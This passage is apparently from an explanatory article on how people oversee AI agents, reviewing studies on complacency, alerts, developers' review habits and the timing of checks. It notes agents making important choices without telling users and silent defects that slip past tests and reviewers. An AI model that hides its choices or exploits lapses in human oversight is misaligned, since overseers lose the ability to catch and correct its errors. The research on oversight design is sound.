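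Complacency can be reasonable up to a point. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described checking a system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it was doing well. If checking takes time and the agent is nearly always right, checking less saves effort until something goes wrong.

A visible failure can bring people's attention back, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants who had already encountered a visible failure did about as well on silent defects as those who hadn't (40% against 39%).

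If the pattern holds, it strengthens the case for event-driven cues over constant ones. A label showing that the coffee has sold out may make the user check the replacement carefully, but the extra care could be gone by the time the agent adds the bin bags. The alert should appear at the step that needs checking, because a general warning at the start of the order would probably wear off.

Silent mistakes don't trigger event-driven cues, however, and the user may take the absence of an alert to mean all is well, just as one participant assumed that code was correct because it had passed the tests. A message such as "No problems found" would encourage this assumption. A message such as "3 items in basket; coffee type not checked" is less reassuring, but it shows the user what they still need to judge.

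### What developers do in practice

Outside experiments, people may not watch agents at all. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly, most of them daily. The developers rarely monitored an agent in real time, most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and they skimmed when they did look.

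They put their effort into the stages before and after a run. Beforehand, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. Afterwards, they reviewed the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is largely because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch. However, most of the daily agent users in the earlier study of Sidecar, the panel that lists an agent's decisions, often watched for errors. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study of software practitioners, how closely people watched depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had.

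The developers also took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. Some treated its plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or scanned a summary for anything odd. When they worked with an unfamiliar programming language or library, some simply trusted the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more output than anyone can read. But trusting the tests would let through the silent defects in the programming experiment.

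Several developers suspected trouble when a run or conversation went on unusually long, a habit that could be useful to designers of ambient cues. Software can measure duration without analyzing the task, so a tab icon could show when an order that normally takes four minutes has taken fifteen. This cue would miss mistakes that don't delay the agent, such as buying the wrong coffee.

People who spotted a problem midway couldn't always fix it easily. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A user who expects to lose work by restarting may let a doubtful run continue.

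The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft, so the findings may not apply to other people who use agents.

### Watch, pause or review afterwards

Researchers disagree about when people should oversee an agent. Some want the user involved throughout, some want the agent to pause at important moments, and others focus on making its finished work easier to check.

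**Watching throughout.** A person who follows the work can object while a choice is still open, and may only realise what they want when they see the agent do something else. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* gives the best support for this view. In its test, 16 people used Pista, a system that let them intervene at every step of an agent's work on a spreadsheet. They found errors that a later review would have missed, and felt that the result was partly their own. The researchers conclude that good oversight requires people to take an active part in decisions as they are made.

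However, Pista's users took part in the work rather than just watching it. Operator's supervisors had less to do and were prone to tunnelling. Users who take part in every step also lose most of the benefit of delegating. Participation suits tasks where the user's judgement shapes the result, such as analysing a budget, better than it suits reordering bin bags.

Pausing the agent at key moments means the user doesn't have to watch, and it limits how far a mistake can spread. If the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 30 steps without an error only 74% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 21%.

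Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model for scheduling the pauses when users check an agent's work. It estimates the time the user will need to confirm the agent's progress, find the first wrong step and correct it, plus the time the agent will then need to redo the work. More frequent pauses add confirmation time but make errors quicker to find and repair. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

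Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, using a simulated agent that made mistakes based on real ones, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item. Pauses during the task reduced the average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. With well-placed pauses, people also know when to check. In an earlier study, six of eight people said they were unsure when to check even though they could take over at any time.

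But the model assumes that users who check the agent's work can tell whether it is right. The programming experiment shows that this assumption can be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues saw the same problem in their earlier study, where participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they saw that the result was odd but missed where it had gone wrong, because they had expected the agent to correct itself. Frequent requests for approval may also lead people to approve by reflex, as Anthropic suspected of Claude Code's users.

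Choosing when to involve a person is also difficult. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, concludes that people often contribute most at decision points and when something unusual happens, but that nobody has established the right threshold for involving them, especially when one person supervises many agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats human attention as a scarce resource and calls for explicit rules on when an agent should stop and ask. Such rules have to weigh the burden of an interruption against the harm the agent could do by carrying on.

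**Reviewing afterwards** lets the user choose a convenient time and judge the finished result as a whole. It is the only one of the three approaches that never interrupts the person or the agent. It also works well when mistakes are easy to recognise and reverse, as with a badly formatted table.

The main weakness of reviewing an agent's work afterward is that it comes too late to stop a payment or an email. A long record is also hard to review well, and presenting it better doesn't necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a redesigned display didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident when they missed one. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tries to narrow the reviewer's task. It tests whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, along with evidence the user can check.

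The three approaches are good at catching different mistakes, so the choice depends on how a mistake would become visible and whether the user could undo it.

| Mistake | Best time to catch it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passes over an option the user would have preferred | While it is choosing | The alternatives may not appear in the result |
| The agent is about to pay or send a message | At a pause just before | A later check can't prevent it |
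| The agent makes an error that is easy to see and undo | Afterwards | Waiting costs little |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes human approval of every action as already under strain. It suggests that people choose among several kinds of oversight based on the task's length and stakes.

For most everyday errands, having the agent pause has the strongest case, because it doesn't depend on the user looking at the right time. The agent should still ask a question the user can answer well. For example, it could ask "Your usual whole beans are sold out. Ground coffee instead?" rather than "Approve this basket?", which leaves the user to find the problem.

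### No experiment isolates the cue

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of an agent's ambient cue by giving people the same agent, task and controls and changing only whether they see a glow. The most relevant comparison of oversight methods, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested four strategies with 48 people on live websites. It doesn't isolate the effect of a cue because the strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

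The Sidekick experiment comes closest to testing whether people who watch agents catch mistakes. Chang and colleagues compared the two versions that had an always-visible window with an ordinary chat that had none. Participants also did both jobs without an agent, and their average total score was 115.

| What participants had | Average spreadsheet errors | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 2.51 | 148 |
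| Chat and a window with text in a fixed colour | 2.32 | 139 |
| Full Sidekick, with changing colours, replays and speech | 1.31 | 163 |

The first two rows are the closest to a direct test of a constant cue. Adding the window made no significant difference to the number of errors, and people who had it didn't score significantly higher than when they worked without an agent. But this window showed text, which some participants found impossible to read while doing sums. A wordless glow would demand less attention but also give them less information.

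Full Sidekick did reduce errors, apparently without making people watch more. People switched to the agent about as often with all three versions (12 to 13 times), and the length of their visits didn't differ significantly. So the improvement probably came from better-timed or better-informed visits, which would mean Sidekick strengthened the later links in the chain as well as the first two.

The colour changes depended on a second AI model, which compared screenshots from before and after each action, judged whether the action had worked, and counted consecutive failures. A real product could do the same, since the method didn't need a list of the errors the researchers had planted. However, the window turned yellow only after more than three failures in a row, and the researchers planted two errors in each column. It isn't clear how often the planted errors changed the colour, or how many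 of them participants found through the replays instead.
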